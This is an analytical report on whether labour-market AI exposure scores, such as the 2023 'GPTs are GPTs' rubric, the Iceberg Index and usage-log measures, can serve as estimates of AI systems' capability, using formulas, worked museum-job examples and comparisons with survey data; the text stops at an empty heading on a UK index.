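# Arguments for and against estimating the current capability of AI systems from labour-market exposure studies

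## How exposure studies score jobs, and what capability means

Economists who study AI exposure score occupations by how much of their work AI could speed up, or by how much of it people already do with AI. Scores typically run from 0 to 1. A score of 0.4 means roughly that AI could substantially speed up two-fifths of the work in that occupation, not that two-fifths of the jobs will disappear. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) point out in *Who Counts as Exposed?* that researchers use the scores to look for early effects of AI on hiring and pay, and that the International Labour Organization (ILO), the International Monetary Fund and the OECD all rely on them to describe which workers AI may affect.

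People also treat the figures as measures of AI itself. A finding that half of all tasks are exposed to AI, for example, may be taken to mean that AI can do half of all tasks. Specialists sometimes write this way too. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026), a critical review from the research arm of the AI company Cohere, describes the best-known set of scores as an answer to whether GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, can perform economically valuable tasks. The raters in the scoring study answered a similar question, but one that differs in an important way.

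### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Early forecasts of automation often judged whole occupations at once. In a much-quoted 2017 study, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne used machine-learning experts' judgements of whether particular occupations were automatable to train a classifier, which then scored the rest. In the ILO's *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), Rossana Merola and colleagues object that this approach conflates occupations with tasks, because it counted a whole occupation as high-risk once enough of its tasks looked automatable.

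Most economists now start from the task, a unit of work that produces some output. A job is a bundle of tasks, and a skill is what a worker brings to a task. Machines tend to take over tasks one at a time. At airports, kiosks took over printing boarding passes and assigning seats, while desk staff went on finding new flights for stranded passengers, with better software than before. The job survived with a different mix of work. A researcher who wants to know how AI affects an occupation therefore needs a list of the tasks people in that occupation do.

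O\*NET, the Occupational Information Network, is a free public database that lists the tasks that make up jobs in the United States. The US Department of Labor sponsors it. By its own account, O\*NET has 1,016 occupational titles, 923 of them with data, and more than 19,000 task statements. Much of the information comes from workers. The Department of Labor describes a rolling survey in which people at randomly sampled businesses fill in standard questionnaires, for about 200 occupations a year. The answers also show which tasks matter most. In O\*NET's *Task Statements* file, a task is "core" if its relevance to the occupation is at least 67% and its average importance is at least 3.0 on a five-point scale. All other tasks are "supplemental".

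A task statement is one sentence long, such as "deliver e-mail confirmation of completed transactions and shipment" for online merchants. It includes no sample of the work, no files, no deadline and no standard of quality, so anyone judging whether AI could help has to imagine them.

### The 2023 rubric

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for scoring jobs against large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a request. The team, from OpenAI, the non-profit OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania, wrote a rubric, or set of instructions, for labelling the 19,265 task statements then in O\*NET. Every label depended on whether access to a language model would cut the time a worker needs for the task by at least half, at equal quality.

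The rubric defines most of the terms in that question. The worker has average expertise for the job, a laptop with the usual equipment, and any software or hardware the task statement mentions, but no other physical tools. The model is the most powerful one OpenAI had at the time. It takes in and produces text, handles about 2,000 words of context, and has no facts from the past year unless the worker supplies them. Equal quality means that the recipient would either not notice or not care that a model had helped with the work.

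Eloundou and colleagues concede that their threshold, halving the time a task takes, is somewhat arbitrary. They chose it partly because raters could apply it easily, and partly because they wanted a high bar, since they expected real savings to fall short of the estimates. They also report that in their own trial labelling the threshold corresponded closely to whether the model, or software built on it, could perform the core of a task or nearly all of it. This is the closest the study comes to linking time saved to what the model can do, and it rests on the team's own judgement.

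A rater then chooses among four labels.

- E0, no exposure: the model saves less than half the time, or the quality drops. The rubric's example is an inspector who adjusts, cleans or repairs faulty products, since more than half of that work needs hands. Tasks that demand a high degree of human contact, such as demonstrations in person, also go here.
- E1, direct exposure: the worker can halve the time with a chat window and nothing more. Writing, editing, translating, coding and summarising documents of medium length all qualify. So does a task of computer scientists, applying theoretical expertise to create new technology, on the ground that a model can pick up the theory in training and the worker can supply the rest in the prompt.
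- E2, exposure through added software: the chat window is not enough, but a rater can easily imagine software on top of the model that would halve the time. Such software might search a company's records or look up recent facts. An allergist's prescribing is E2 in the rubric, because the model can suggest diagnoses and write the prescription while a doctor still has to make the decision.
- E3, exposure through images: the saving depends on a system that can also read, caption and create pictures, for example to extract text from a scanned page.

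Both humans and an early version of GPT-4 applied these labels. The human raters were the researchers themselves and contractors who had already reviewed the output of OpenAI's models. They mostly labelled O\*NET's 2,087 "detailed work activities", which are broader than tasks, and the researchers then carried the labels over to the tasks. This can hide differences between tasks that share an activity. For example, a casino cashier and an online merchant both execute financial transactions, but the cashier hands over money at a window and the merchant sits at a computer. GPT-4 labelled every task together with its occupation, and it broadly agreed with the humans at the level of whole occupations.

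GPT-4 here read a sentence and chose a label, as the human raters did. No model attempted the inspector's or the allergist's task and had its work graded. This report calls scores of this kind "rated exposure."

### From labels to a score

To turn labels into a score for an occupation, Eloundou and colleagues gave each label a credit and took a weighted average over the tasks:

score = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

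Here w is the weight of a task, c is the credit for its label, and the weights in an occupation add up to 1. E0 always gets 0 and E1 always gets 1. The team set the credit for E2 in three ways. Alpha gives it 0, so only direct exposure counts. Beta gives it 0.5, because someone must still invest in building and installing the software. Zeta gives it 1. All three totals treat E3 as E2. Alpha serves as a lower bound and zeta as an upper bound, and the team used beta unless it said otherwise.

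Take an invented job, membership officer at a small museum, with four tasks of equal weight.

| Task | Label | Alpha | Beta | Zeta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write renewal letters to members from a list of points | E1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Find and summarise a member's past letters in the museum's files | E2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Copy details from scanned application forms into a spreadsheet | E3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
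| Greet members and guide them round new exhibitions | E0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score for the job | | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The scores also depend on how tasks are weighted. In most of their results, Eloundou and colleagues gave core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. If guiding visitors is supplemental and the other three tasks are core, each core task has a weight of two-sevenths and guiding has a weight of one-seventh, so the scores rise to 0.29, 0.57 and 0.86.

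The alpha and zeta columns are based on the same four judgements by the raters about the same model. The job scores as a quarter exposed under alpha and three-quarters exposed under zeta because the columns give different credit, called the integration weight, for software that may not exist yet. Mouchel and colleagues, who regard the weight as a choice that no data can settle, measured its effect across the American economy. With GPT-4's labels from 2023, the number of US workers in occupations that score above one half is 5.5 million if the weight is 0, 36.2 million if it is 0.5, and 74.1 million if it is 1. Eloundou and colleagues published all three totals, so a careful reader can see the whole range. But a reader who sees only one total, without its weight, cannot tell how much of it reflects a model and how much reflects hypothetical software.

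### What the 2023 study found

The headline results are now history, and they need their totals attached.

With a chat window alone, about 15% of tasks met the threshold (alpha), and the human and GPT-4 labels gave nearly the same share. With added software, the share rose to 47% by the human labels and 56% by GPT-4's (zeta). The two best-known figures, which are based on beta, are that about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% were in occupations with at least half of their tasks exposed.

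The wording of those last two figures is loose, because beta gives each E2 task half weight rather than simply counting tasks. A job whose tasks are all E2 scores exactly 0.5 and so reaches the "half" line, although a chatbot alone would halve the time for none of its tasks and imagined software would halve it for all of them. A job reaches the 10% line if one task in five is E2 and the rest are E0.

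The share of workers with more than half their tasks exposed depends heavily on which systems are counted. By the human labels, it was 3% for the model alone and up to 49% when software and image systems counted in full. In the version of *GPTs are GPTs* that the journal *Science* published in 2024, the corresponding shares of jobs were 1.8% and just over 46%.

Occupations that involve text and code scored high for exposure, and manual occupations scored low. Human labellers rated 76.5% of interpreters' and translators' tasks as directly exposed, and GPT-4 rated all of mathematicians' tasks that way. For 34 occupations, including dishwashers, stonemasons and tire repairers, neither the human labellers nor GPT-4 rated any task as exposed. Better-paid occupations tended to score higher, the reverse of the pattern in Frey and Osborne's older forecasts.

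These labels apply to a model that could take in about 2,000 words and could not look anything up. Ordinary chatbots can now do much of what the rubric assigned to added software. Mouchel and colleagues rewrote the definitions in 2026, keeping the four labels but replacing the imagined system with one that can plan, browse the public web and work in office programs through the worker's own access. That system can look up a recent fact without extra software. The 2023 scores are still the most cited, according to Lund and colleagues, who complain that the limits Eloundou and colleagues set out "do not always travel with them".

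### Other measures of exposure

Rated exposure is one of several kinds of exposure measure. Ability-matched measures link progress in fields of AI such as image recognition to the human abilities that each occupation requires. Patent-matched measures compare the wording of AI patents with the wording of task statements. Usage-based measures match records of what people do with chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude or Microsoft's Copilot to O\*NET tasks; these records are called observed use. *Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) uses a newer variant. It matches about 888,000 published instruction files for AI agents (systems that carry out work in several steps toward a goal) to O\*NET tasks, on the reasoning that writing such a file shows more commitment than typing a question.

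None of these is a direct evaluation, in which an AI system attempts a task and someone grades the output.

### Capability, usefulness, adoption and employment

People often confuse capability, usefulness, adoption and employment effects. Capability is what an AI system can do at a stated quality and reliability, given the task, the information it needs and stated tools. Usefulness is whether access to the system helps a particular worker with a particular task, for instance by saving time. Adoption is whether workers and firms use it. The employment effect is how that use affects hiring, hours and pay.

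The conditions in the definition of capability affect whether a system counts as capable. A model that gets nine summaries in ten right is good enough for someone who will check them, but perhaps useless to someone who cannot. Access to tools also changes the answer. Eloundou and colleagues observe that GPT-4 on its own does not know what time it is, but that "it's easy enough to give it a watch". Whether GPT-4 can tell the time therefore depends on whether one means the model alone or the model with a watch.

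Suppose the museum's director would sign 95 in 100 of a model's renewal letters without changes. The model then has the capability to write them, but it may still be of little use if the officer already has a template that takes two minutes to fill in, or if checking each letter takes as long as writing it. Even if the model would save an hour a day, the museum may forbid it because the letters contain members' addresses. And if the museum does adopt it, the officer may spend the hour recruiting new members, so that the museum ends up needing two officers rather than none.

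Each of these gaps appears in real cases. The rubric contains an example of the gap between capability and usefulness. It labels booking a table at a restaurant E2 because booking software already exists and it is unclear what a language model would add. The doubt is about how much extra time the model would save, not whether it could handle a booking. A model can also be very useful on a task it could not do alone. If it drafts the routine parts of a report, leaving the hard judgement to the writer, and this halves the time the report takes, the task is labelled E1.

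A good field study can measure how useful an AI system is without establishing its capability. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) cites research on a large call centre where staff with an AI assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour, with larger gains for less experienced workers. The result shows that the assistant helped, but not how many of the calls it could have handled by itself. A 15% gain would also fall far short of the rubric's threshold if it were the time saved on a single task.

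Cost is the main reason a useful technology may not be adopted. Nissan has used robots heavily in its Japanese car plants and much less in India, where labour is cheaper, though the robots were presumably no less capable there. Habit and organisation also affect adoption, and the rubric allows them to influence the label. Its explanation of the E2 label for negotiating contracts includes the point that many people would have to accept new tools before the time saving could appear. A rater who follows that example is judging adoption as well as what a model can do.

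The researchers who produce exposure scores almost all agree that the scores do not predict labour-market outcomes. Merola and colleagues at the ILO conclude that the indicators show technological susceptibility, not labour-market outcomes. They stress that higher productivity can lower prices and expand demand, which in the past has contributed to net job growth even as machines took over tasks. Murugan and colleagues, who computed exposure for 141 countries, likewise do not treat their figures as a forecast of adoption, wages or job losses.

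Researchers agree less about which of the remaining ideas the 2023 scores represent. Mouchel and colleagues class them as a measure of "theoretical capability". Lee and colleagues distinguish four nested layers: what AI can do, what existing tools make usable, what workers use, and what workers hand over to AI for good. They place the 2023 scores in the layer of available tools, because the scores count what a model could do together with plausible software. Neither label fits perfectly, because much of the software behind E2 did not exist in 2023, and the threshold is based on a worker's time, which is not part of capability alone. Taken literally, the raters judged usefulness, meaning whether a worker with this help would finish in half the time. Their answer depends partly on capability, but also on the speed of existing methods and the time it takes to check a model's work.

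Eloundou and colleagues were more careful about this than many of their readers. They describe the score as an estimate of the "technical capacity to make human labor more efficient", and add that social, economic and regulatory conditions also affect whether that capacity leads to any actual gain or loss of work. They did not predict how fast firms would adopt the models or present the labels as a test of the models. They recommended, among other future studies, one that would examine the actual capabilities and limits of the best models on workers' activities, and they warned that performance in practice might differ from performance in theory, particularly on complex, open-ended and specialised tasks.

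## What must be true for an exposure score to reveal capability

On 27 November 2025, *Fortune* ran an article headlined "AI can already replace nearly 12% of the U.S. workforce". The number came from the Iceberg Index, which researchers from MIT, Oak Ridge National Laboratory and several partners built to help American states plan for AI. *The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) estimated that AI systems can perform skills worth 11.7% of American wages, or about $1.2 trillion.

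No AI system attempted any of that work for the study. The team catalogued more than 13,000 AI tools, had language models infer from each tool's description which occupational skills it could perform, and had people review the matches. A skill counted as automatable if a language model could use existing tools for the relevant tasks, and a demonstration in one setting was enough. The team compared its results with outside data in two ways, but neither tested whether the tools work. The first comparison showed that people tend to move between occupations that the team's method treats as similar. The second sorted states into three groups by exposure and again by use of the chatbot Claude, and 69% of states landed in the same group both times. It covered only technology occupations, which account for 2.2% of wages, not the wider 11.7%.

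In the FAQ for MIT's *The Iceberg Index*, the team explains that a score of 12% means AI overlaps with skills that carry 12% of an occupation's wage value, "not 12% of jobs", and that the Index does not model economic incentives. Smith (2025), in *MIT report*, nevertheless told Fortune's readers that AI was now "advanced and cheap enough" to do work equal to nearly 12% of US jobs. The article included the usual warning that the figure does not predict job losses, but no warning about the claim that AI can do the work.

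Chopra and colleagues are partly to blame for confusion about whether the Index measures capability. They distinguish it from tests of AI models with the phrase "Systemic exposure, not task capability", but then advise policymakers to read it as a "capability map". They also call it an upper bound in one place and conservative in another. There is a basis for both descriptions, because assuming that a skill shown in one occupation transfers to others raises the figure, while counting only tools already on the market lowers it. Nobody can tell from the number which effect is larger.

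A second estimate shows how much the method matters. Two days earlier, Fortune (2025) had reported that, according to the McKinsey Global Institute, current technology could in theory automate about 57% of US work hours. Robotics and Automation News (2025) attributes 44% to software agents and 13% to robots. The Iceberg figure leaves robots out, so 44% is the closer comparison. It is almost four times as large, so the two figures cannot both be the share of work that AI can do. McKinsey counts hours and Iceberg counts wages, but that is unlikely to explain the gap, because desk work tends to pay better than manual work and weighting by pay should raise its share.

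### From ability to score

Exposure scores depend on an AI system's ability and on several other things. For a given system, let aᵢ be its ability on task i, defined as the share of its attempts, from 0 to 1, that meet a stated standard when it has the information and tools it needs. Four steps lead from this ability to a rated exposure score.

- The system saves some share of a worker's time, sᵢ = gᵢ(aᵢ). The function g has a subscript because the same ability saves more time on some tasks than on others.
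- A rater, who has not measured the saving, forms a belief about it, bᵢ = sᵢ + eᵢ, where eᵢ is the rater's error.
- A threshold turns the belief into a label, and the label earns a credit. With direct exposure only, cᵢ = 1 if bᵢ is at least 0.5, and cᵢ = 0 otherwise.
- Weights turn the credits into a score, S, their weighted average.

Anyone who knows all the abilities, errors and weights can compute S. Inferring AI's many abilities from that one number is possible only under certain conditions.

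First, the score must describe the abilities of a particular system at a particular date. Raters using the 2023 rubric were asked to consider OpenAI's most powerful model. At the time of labelling, ChatGPT used the older GPT-3.5 models, but Eloundou and colleagues write that they were strongly motivated by what they had seen of GPT-4 and of the software partners were building on it. They add that the rubric does not necessarily refer to any particular model. Tasks labelled E2 are harder still to tie to a system, because the system includes software that the rater imagined. *The Iceberg Index* has a date, but it covers 13,000 tools, and no single system has all their skills.

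The raters must also be accurate. Even if random errors in their estimates of time saved average out to zero over thousands of tasks, the errors in their exposure labels may not. Suppose that AI would save 45% of the time on each of 100 tasks and 55% on each of ten others, and that a task counts as exposed if AI saves at least 50%. Only ten tasks are truly exposed. If the raters misjudge every task by ten percentage points, half the time upwards and half the time downwards, they will wrongly label 50 of the first group as exposed and miss five of the second. They will therefore count 55 exposed tasks instead of ten.

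The threshold, in turn, must correspond to some known ability, and a simple model shows why it may not. Suppose a task takes 1 unit of time by hand, and prompting the system and checking its output takes k units. The system succeeds in a share a of attempts, checking catches every failure, and after a failure the worker does the whole task by hand. The expected time with AI is then k + (1 − a), so the worker's time falls by at least half, as E1 requires, only if a is at least 0.5 + k. If k is 0.1, a system that succeeds six times in ten gets E1. If k is 0.4, it must succeed nine times in ten. If k is above 0.5, even a perfect system gets E0 as long as its output is checked. An E0 label can therefore reflect the time spent on checking rather than a failing of the AI. In real work, a flawed draft may still save time, and then a system can get E1 with a lower success rate than this model requires.

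Some researchers use a graded scale instead of a single threshold. In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025), language models score each task's automation potential from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. This records the rater's belief in more detail but doesn't make it more accurate.

The list of tasks must also describe the real work. Eloundou and colleagues warn that dividing jobs into tasks may leave out skills that people need but never write down, and that some tasks depend on the results of earlier ones. They concede that their analysis "would largely be invalidated" if the breakdown misrepresents most work. Dependence between tasks matters a good deal for capability, because errors accumulate over a sequence. If a system succeeds nine times in ten at each of four steps, and its failures are independent, it completes the whole sequence only about 66 times in 100.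 A score that averages over separate tasks still gives full credit for all four. Lund and colleagues note that the lists also change, with O\*NET's editors adding, dropping and re-rating tasks in twelve quarterly updates since 2023, and that the database has no separate category for the data workers whose labour goes into AI systems.

An exposure score also depends on how tasks and jobs are weighted. Eloundou and colleagues note that ignoring each task's importance to a job produces some odd results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers. Importance, working time and wages are reasonable weights for studying the labour market, but none of them is a property of AI. If American firms hired twice as many translators, the exposed share of the workforce would rise even if no AI model changed. The integration weight is even harder to justify as part of a measure of ability if, as Mouchel and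 colleagues hold, no data can settle it.

Finally, the score must still have room to rise. A task's credit cannot exceed 1, so once a system earns full credit for a task, further improvement on that task cannot affect the score.

### Two systems with one score

The job of the museum's membership officer, which has four tasks of equal weight, shows how these conditions work together. Suppose two AI assistants are available. Both can open the museum's letter files, but neither can read scanned forms or guide visitors. The score counts only direct exposure, and the raters judge every saving correctly.

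With the weak assistant, 60% of the renewal letters and 60% of the summaries are good enough to use. Prompting and checking take a tenth of the time the officer would need to do the work by hand, so the officer saves 0.6 − 0.1, or exactly half, of that time. The strong assistant works at the level of an expert and its output is good enough 99% of the time, so the museum lets it do both tasks alone.

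| Task | Weak: ability | Weak: time saved | Weak: credit | Strong: ability | Strong: time saved | Strong: credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write renewal letters | 0.60 | 50% | 1 | 0.99 | 99% | 1 |
| Summarise past letters | 0.60 | 50% | 1 | 0.99 | 99% | 1 |
| Copy details from scanned forms | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Greet and guide members | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Score for the job | | | 0.50 | | | 0.50 |

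Both assistants score 0.50, although the museum could sensibly leave only one of them unsupervised. A third assistant that succeeds 59 times in 100 saves 49% of the officer's time on each of the two tasks, misses the threshold both times and scores 0. Its success rate is one percentage point below that of the weaker of the first two assistants, but its score is 0.50 lower, even though the 39-point gap between those two made no difference to their scores.

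The problem is less serious with a full database than with four tasks. Examiners mark many exam questions simply right or wrong, but the total still gives some measure of a student's ability, because the questions differ in difficulty and a better student gets further. Similarly, with 19,000 tasks, the threshold falls at many different levels of ability, and a stronger system should pass it more often. But if two systems both halve the time on every task in a set, their scores can't show which is more capable, just as an exam can't distinguish two students who both get every question right. Adding tasks also doesn't average away errors that all raters share.

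### The chain for observed use

Observed use seems to avoid the rater, since it starts from what people do. It has its own chain, however. Let uᵢ be the number of times task i appears in one company's logs over some period:

uᵢ = dᵢ × pᵢ × qᵢ

Here dᵢ is how often the task comes up, pᵢ is the share of those occasions on which someone turns to AI, and qᵢ is the share of those uses that reach this company's system and that researchers match to the right task. Ability affects only pᵢ, which also depends on whether people have access to a system, can pay for it, have their employer's permission and are in the habit of using it. People also act on what they think the system can do, and their beliefs may be out of date.

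A low count can therefore have many causes. If the museum forbids its staff to use the strong assistant, its logs will look the same as if the assistant could not write. A free weak assistant may have more recorded use than an expensive strong one. A more capable system could even reduce the count by finishing in one conversation what used to take five.

*Labor market impacts of AI* (Anthropic, March 2026) discusses a pharmacy task, authorising drug refills and sending prescription information to pharmacies, that the 2023 raters labelled as fully exposed. Anthropic had never observed Claude doing this task, but its researchers still think the label is right. They list several reasons why a feasible task may not show up in use, including legal limits, the need for particular software, human checking and the limits of the models themselves. It is impossible to tell from a zero in the logs which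 of these reasons applies. Mouchel and colleagues found a positive value for only 7.6% of the O\*NET tasks that they matched to Anthropic's data.

A positive count in usage logs is better evidence of capability than a zero count, but it shows only that people found the system worth trying. Repeated use makes some benefit likely, but a log entry alone does not show whether the output was correct or how much of the task the person did.

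Anthropic's measure, which the company calls observed exposure, depends partly on the older ratings. Under the formula set out by Mouchel and colleagues, a task counts only if it appears at least 100 times in the work-related data and its 2023 score was at least 0.5. A task that the raters scored below 0.5 therefore stays at zero however often people use Claude for it. This makes agreement between the measure and the older ratings weaker evidence than it looks. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of working conditions and AI exposure, includes a similar hybrid score and rules it out as independent evidence of adoption for the same reason.

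The two chains are easy to confuse when their results appear on the same chart. Anthropic's chart plots the 2023 ratings, labelled "theoretical capability", next to its own measure of Claude's coverage. For computer and mathematical occupations, the ratings come to 94% and Claude's coverage to 33%. A Fortune article by Angelo (2026) describes adoption, in a caption to an image of the research, as a fraction of what AI tools "are capable of performing". The caption omits the word "theoretical" and doesn't indicate that the larger figure consists of judgements about the models of early 2023, with half credit where someone still had to build additional software. Anthropic itself notes that those ratings would benefit from an update.

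### Level, profile and trend

How much these conditions matter depends on what a reader wants to infer: how capable AI is overall (its level), which kinds of task it does better or worse (its profile), or how fast it is improving (its trend). The same scores may support only some of these inferences, because an error that invalidates one can cancel out in another.

| Condition | Level | Profile | Trend |
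|---|---|---|---|
| System and date | One identified system | The same system for every task | An identified system for each date |
| Rater error | Small, with no overall bias | Not linked to the kind of task | The same at each date |
| Threshold | Matches a known ability | Matches the same ability for each kind of task | The same at each date |
| Task list | Covers the real work | Covers each kind of task fairly | The same tasks at each date |
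| Weights | Justified in their own right | Matter for comparing jobs, much less for single tasks | The same at each date |
| Room on the scale | Few tasks at the maximum | Kinds of task not all at the maximum | Enough tasks still below the maximum |

"AI can already replace nearly 12% of the U.S. workforce" is a claim about an absolute level, which is the hardest kind to support because bias at any step of the estimate directly affects the number. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* averaged ratings from eight language models, partly because the models did not fully agree on absolute levels. Averaging reduces the effect of one unusual rater but does not correct an error that all eight share.

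Estimating which tasks AI does better than others requires weaker assumptions than estimating its overall level of capability. A rater who is somewhat too generous about every task will still rank translation above tyre repair. Mouchel and colleagues provide good evidence that the level of exposure scores can change substantially with little change in the ranking. They had seven language models rate the same tasks twice, once with little guidance and once with news and research passages, facts about the workplace and instructions to break the task into parts. The average task score was 0.465 with little guidance and 0.311 with the extra material, a drop of a third. When they compared tasks that had recorded Claude use with tasks that did not, the task with recorded use ranked higher in 81% of pairs with little guidance and 80% with the extra material. This comparison checks the ranking only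 against one company's logs.

But Profile has its own weakness, in the function g. Suppose checking takes longer in medicine than in marketing. A system with equal ability in both fields will then get more E1 labels in marketing, and a reader will conclude that it is worse at medicine. Labelling that is equally generous in every field doesn't change the ranking, but an obstacle that affects one kind of work more than another looks the same in the scores as a difference in ability.

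Exposure scores can show a trend in capability even if they have a large bias, as long as the bias stays constant. A rater who is always a year too optimistic will report much the same rise, a year early. But measuring a trend requires repeated scoring, and the best-known scores are a single snapshot from 2023. Researchers who keep using them will see no progress in AI, however much the models improve. Lund and colleagues estimate that the best models gained about 26% on an index of test performance from the research group Epoch AI over the three years to 2026.

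New ratings solve this only if little besides the AI changes. In 2023, E1 referred to a chat window, but *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (Mouchel and colleagues, 2026) defines it in terms of an AI agent. If a task moves from E2 to E1 between the two studies, the cause may be a better model, a wider definition of what comes with the model, or a different rater. To separate these causes, researchers would have to give the same raters the same tasks and threshold, and change only the description of the AI system.

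## The case for rated exposure as a broad estimate of capability

Researchers who rate exposure often describe the result as a measure of what AI can do. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, call exposure "a statement about capability, not a measure of adoption". They prefer it to usage data because AI developers determine what the technology can do, whereas use depends on the workers and firms whose employment they want to study. The ILO's 2026 brief similarly concludes that exposure indicators show where AI is "technically able to perform tasks". That claim is about which kinds of work AI can do, not what share of all work it can do. The brief advises governments to treat the scores as early warnings that the tasks in a job may change, and to read them alongside employment data and surveys of AI use.

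### What ratings offer that tests lack

To test an AI system on a job, someone has to collect realistic tasks, supply the files a worker would have, and find qualified people to grade the output, which limits tests to a small number of jobs. Someone rating a task's exposure to AI needs only the task statement. Dominski and colleagues split O\*NET's 19,281 tasks into 99,157 subtasks and had three language models rate all of them. Their scores cover occupations with over 99% of US employment. The survey of AI use that they compared with their scores had at least 20 respondents in only 143 occupations. For a question about the whole economy, a rough estimate for every job may well be more useful than a precise one for a dozen. Full coverage also removes the risk of picking unrepresentative jobs.

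Ratings also estimate the share of working time a model would save, which an employer can convert into hours and wages. An employer can do much less with the fact that a model answers 80% of the questions in an exam. But time saved can be a poor measure of ability. For the study's task of preparing a tax return, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the three raters, estimated that a reasoning model (a language model that works through a problem in steps before answering) would save 48% of the preparer's time. It also estimated that the model could complete none of the six subtasks alone to a professional standard.

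Ratings are also available sooner than data on use, because researchers can rate a model's effect on every occupation as soon as it comes out, while adoption takes years. Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, analysed a survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, most of whom responded in the first half of 2024. Overall, 12% used generative AI at work, but the share ranged from under 3% in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg. Chatbots may be somewhat worse in Bosnian than in French, but not by enough to explain a gap that large, so an estimate of capability based on use in Bosnia would have been far too low. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* defends ratings on this ground, arguing that data on use can "severely understate actual AI capabilities" in sectors where organisations are slow to adopt.

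Rating is also cheap. Dominski and colleagues paid about $520 in fees for their three models to rate every task, and they put the cost of adding another model at $50 to $150. The ILO likewise lists low cost and easy updating among the strengths of ratings by language models. Researchers can therefore repeat the exercise when AI improves, or reword the question and see how much the ratings change. For example, Dominski and colleagues asked for two versions of some ratings, one for the technology alone and one that allowed for costs, regulation and employers' readiness. For AI agents, the average score was 55.4 out of 100 in the first version and 43.6 in the second, although the two ranked tasks almost identically. The team used the second version, so its "statement about capability" already includes some obstacles to adoption.

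The last argument is that ratings can cover work that is hard to turn into a test. Calming an angry customer or mentoring a new colleague has no answer key, and the result may not be clear for months. A rater can still consider which parts of such work consist of reading, writing or analysis, and which depend on a person being there. Researchers can also pool the judgements of several raters, as Dominski and colleagues did, although the ratings from their three models were more consistent on the ranking of tasks than on the level of exposure.

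### Did the ratings anticipate use?

The best evidence for the ratings is that they predicted which tasks people would later use AI for. Anthropic took the Claude use recorded in four of its reports and grouped it by each task's 2023 rating. Tasks with a beta of 1, where a chat window alone should halve the time, accounted for 68% of use. Tasks rated 0.5 accounted for 29%, and tasks rated 0 for 3%.

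These shares mean little without the number of tasks in each class. In the study by Eloundou and colleagues, GPT-4 rated about 14% of tasks at 1, 42% at 0.5 and 44% at 0. Dividing each class's share of use by its share of tasks gives its use per task, where 1 is the average.

| 2023 rating | Share of tasks | Share of Claude use | Use per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 68% | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 42% | 29% | 0.7 |
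| 0 | 44% | 3% | 0.07 |

A task rated 1 therefore drew about seven times as much use as a task rated 0.5, and about 70 times as much as a task rated 0. If Anthropic instead grouped the tasks by the human labels, the second ratio would be about 80. Tasks rated 0.5 or higher received 97% of use, compared with the 56% they would have received if people had spread their use evenly over all tasks. In 2023, raters who had only read task statements identified the kinds of work that people later brought to another company's chatbot.

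Claude's users are not typical workers, but a broader survey gives a similar result. Dominski and colleagues compared the 2023 ratings, with full credit for added software, with the share of American workers in 141 occupations who reported using generative AI at work between August 2025 and May 2026. The correlation was 0.73, so the ratings account for a little over half of the variation between occupations. In one odd case, 35% of the group that includes dining-room attendants and bartenders' helpers reported using AI, not far below the 43% of web developers, though estimates from samples this small can be erratic.

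Murugan and colleagues found that exposure also predicts differences in use between countries. In their fitted relationship, a country with an exposure score 0.10 higher has 12 times as much use of Claude per working-age person. This is weaker evidence about AI capability, since people in different countries use largely the same models. The result mostly shows that countries with more desk work use chatbots more.

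A rater who asked only whether a task involves a computer would have predicted much of the 70-fold gap, because few people would ask a chatbot to do a manual task such as mending a tyre. The sevenfold gap between tasks rated 1 and 0.5 is more impressive, but tasks rated 0.5 need software beyond a chat window, so a chatbot's logs would contain fewer of them even if the rating were right.

In Henseke's European survey, exposure ratings predicted AI use even after accounting for computer use. Among the fifth of workers in the least exposed occupations, 1.5% used AI, compared with nearly a quarter in the most exposed fifth. Among workers of similar age and sex in the same country, use was 10.1 percentage points higher for each standard deviation of exposure. This difference fell to 6.6 points after Henseke also adjusted for education, seniority and computer use. Further adjustment for employment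 status, workplace size and industry reduced it to 4.9 points, about half the original difference, so the ratings contain information beyond whether someone works at a computer.

Use is also concentrated in a few kinds of work. In the Claude data that *Who Uses AI?* (2026) analyses, the occupation with the most use had about 59 times the average in the first wave and 55 times in the fifth. Anthropic notes that people use Claude extensively for coding, and that 30% of workers are in occupations whose tasks appeared too rarely to count. The 68% is therefore a total across tasks with very uneven use. About 2,700 O\*NET tasks are rated 1. If 100 of them drew nearly all the use, the total would be the same, and we would learn almost nothing from the logs about the other 2,600.

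### Why use does not fix a level

Even a perfect match between ratings and use would not establish how capable AI is. If people use AI for each task in proportion to the time it saves them, the match could be perfect in two possible worlds with different levels of capability.

| 2023 rating | Time saved, world A | Time saved, world B | Share of use in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 35% | 68% |
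| 0.5 | 10% | 5% | 29% |
| 0 | 1% | 0.5% | 3% |

In world A, AI halves the time for every task rated 1, as the raters expected, while in world B it halves the time for no task. Both worlds produce the shares that Anthropic reported, because the shares depend only on the relative size of the time savings. Total use would be higher in world A, but it depends on much besides ability, so it cannot show which world we are in either.

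Another difficulty is that the ratings concerned the models of early 2023, whereas the logs record how people used later and better ones. If people now use Claude for a task that raters labelled E1 in 2023, the label was a good guide to how AI would develop, but GPT-4 may not have been able to halve the time for that task then, even though the raters said it could.

### The UK index

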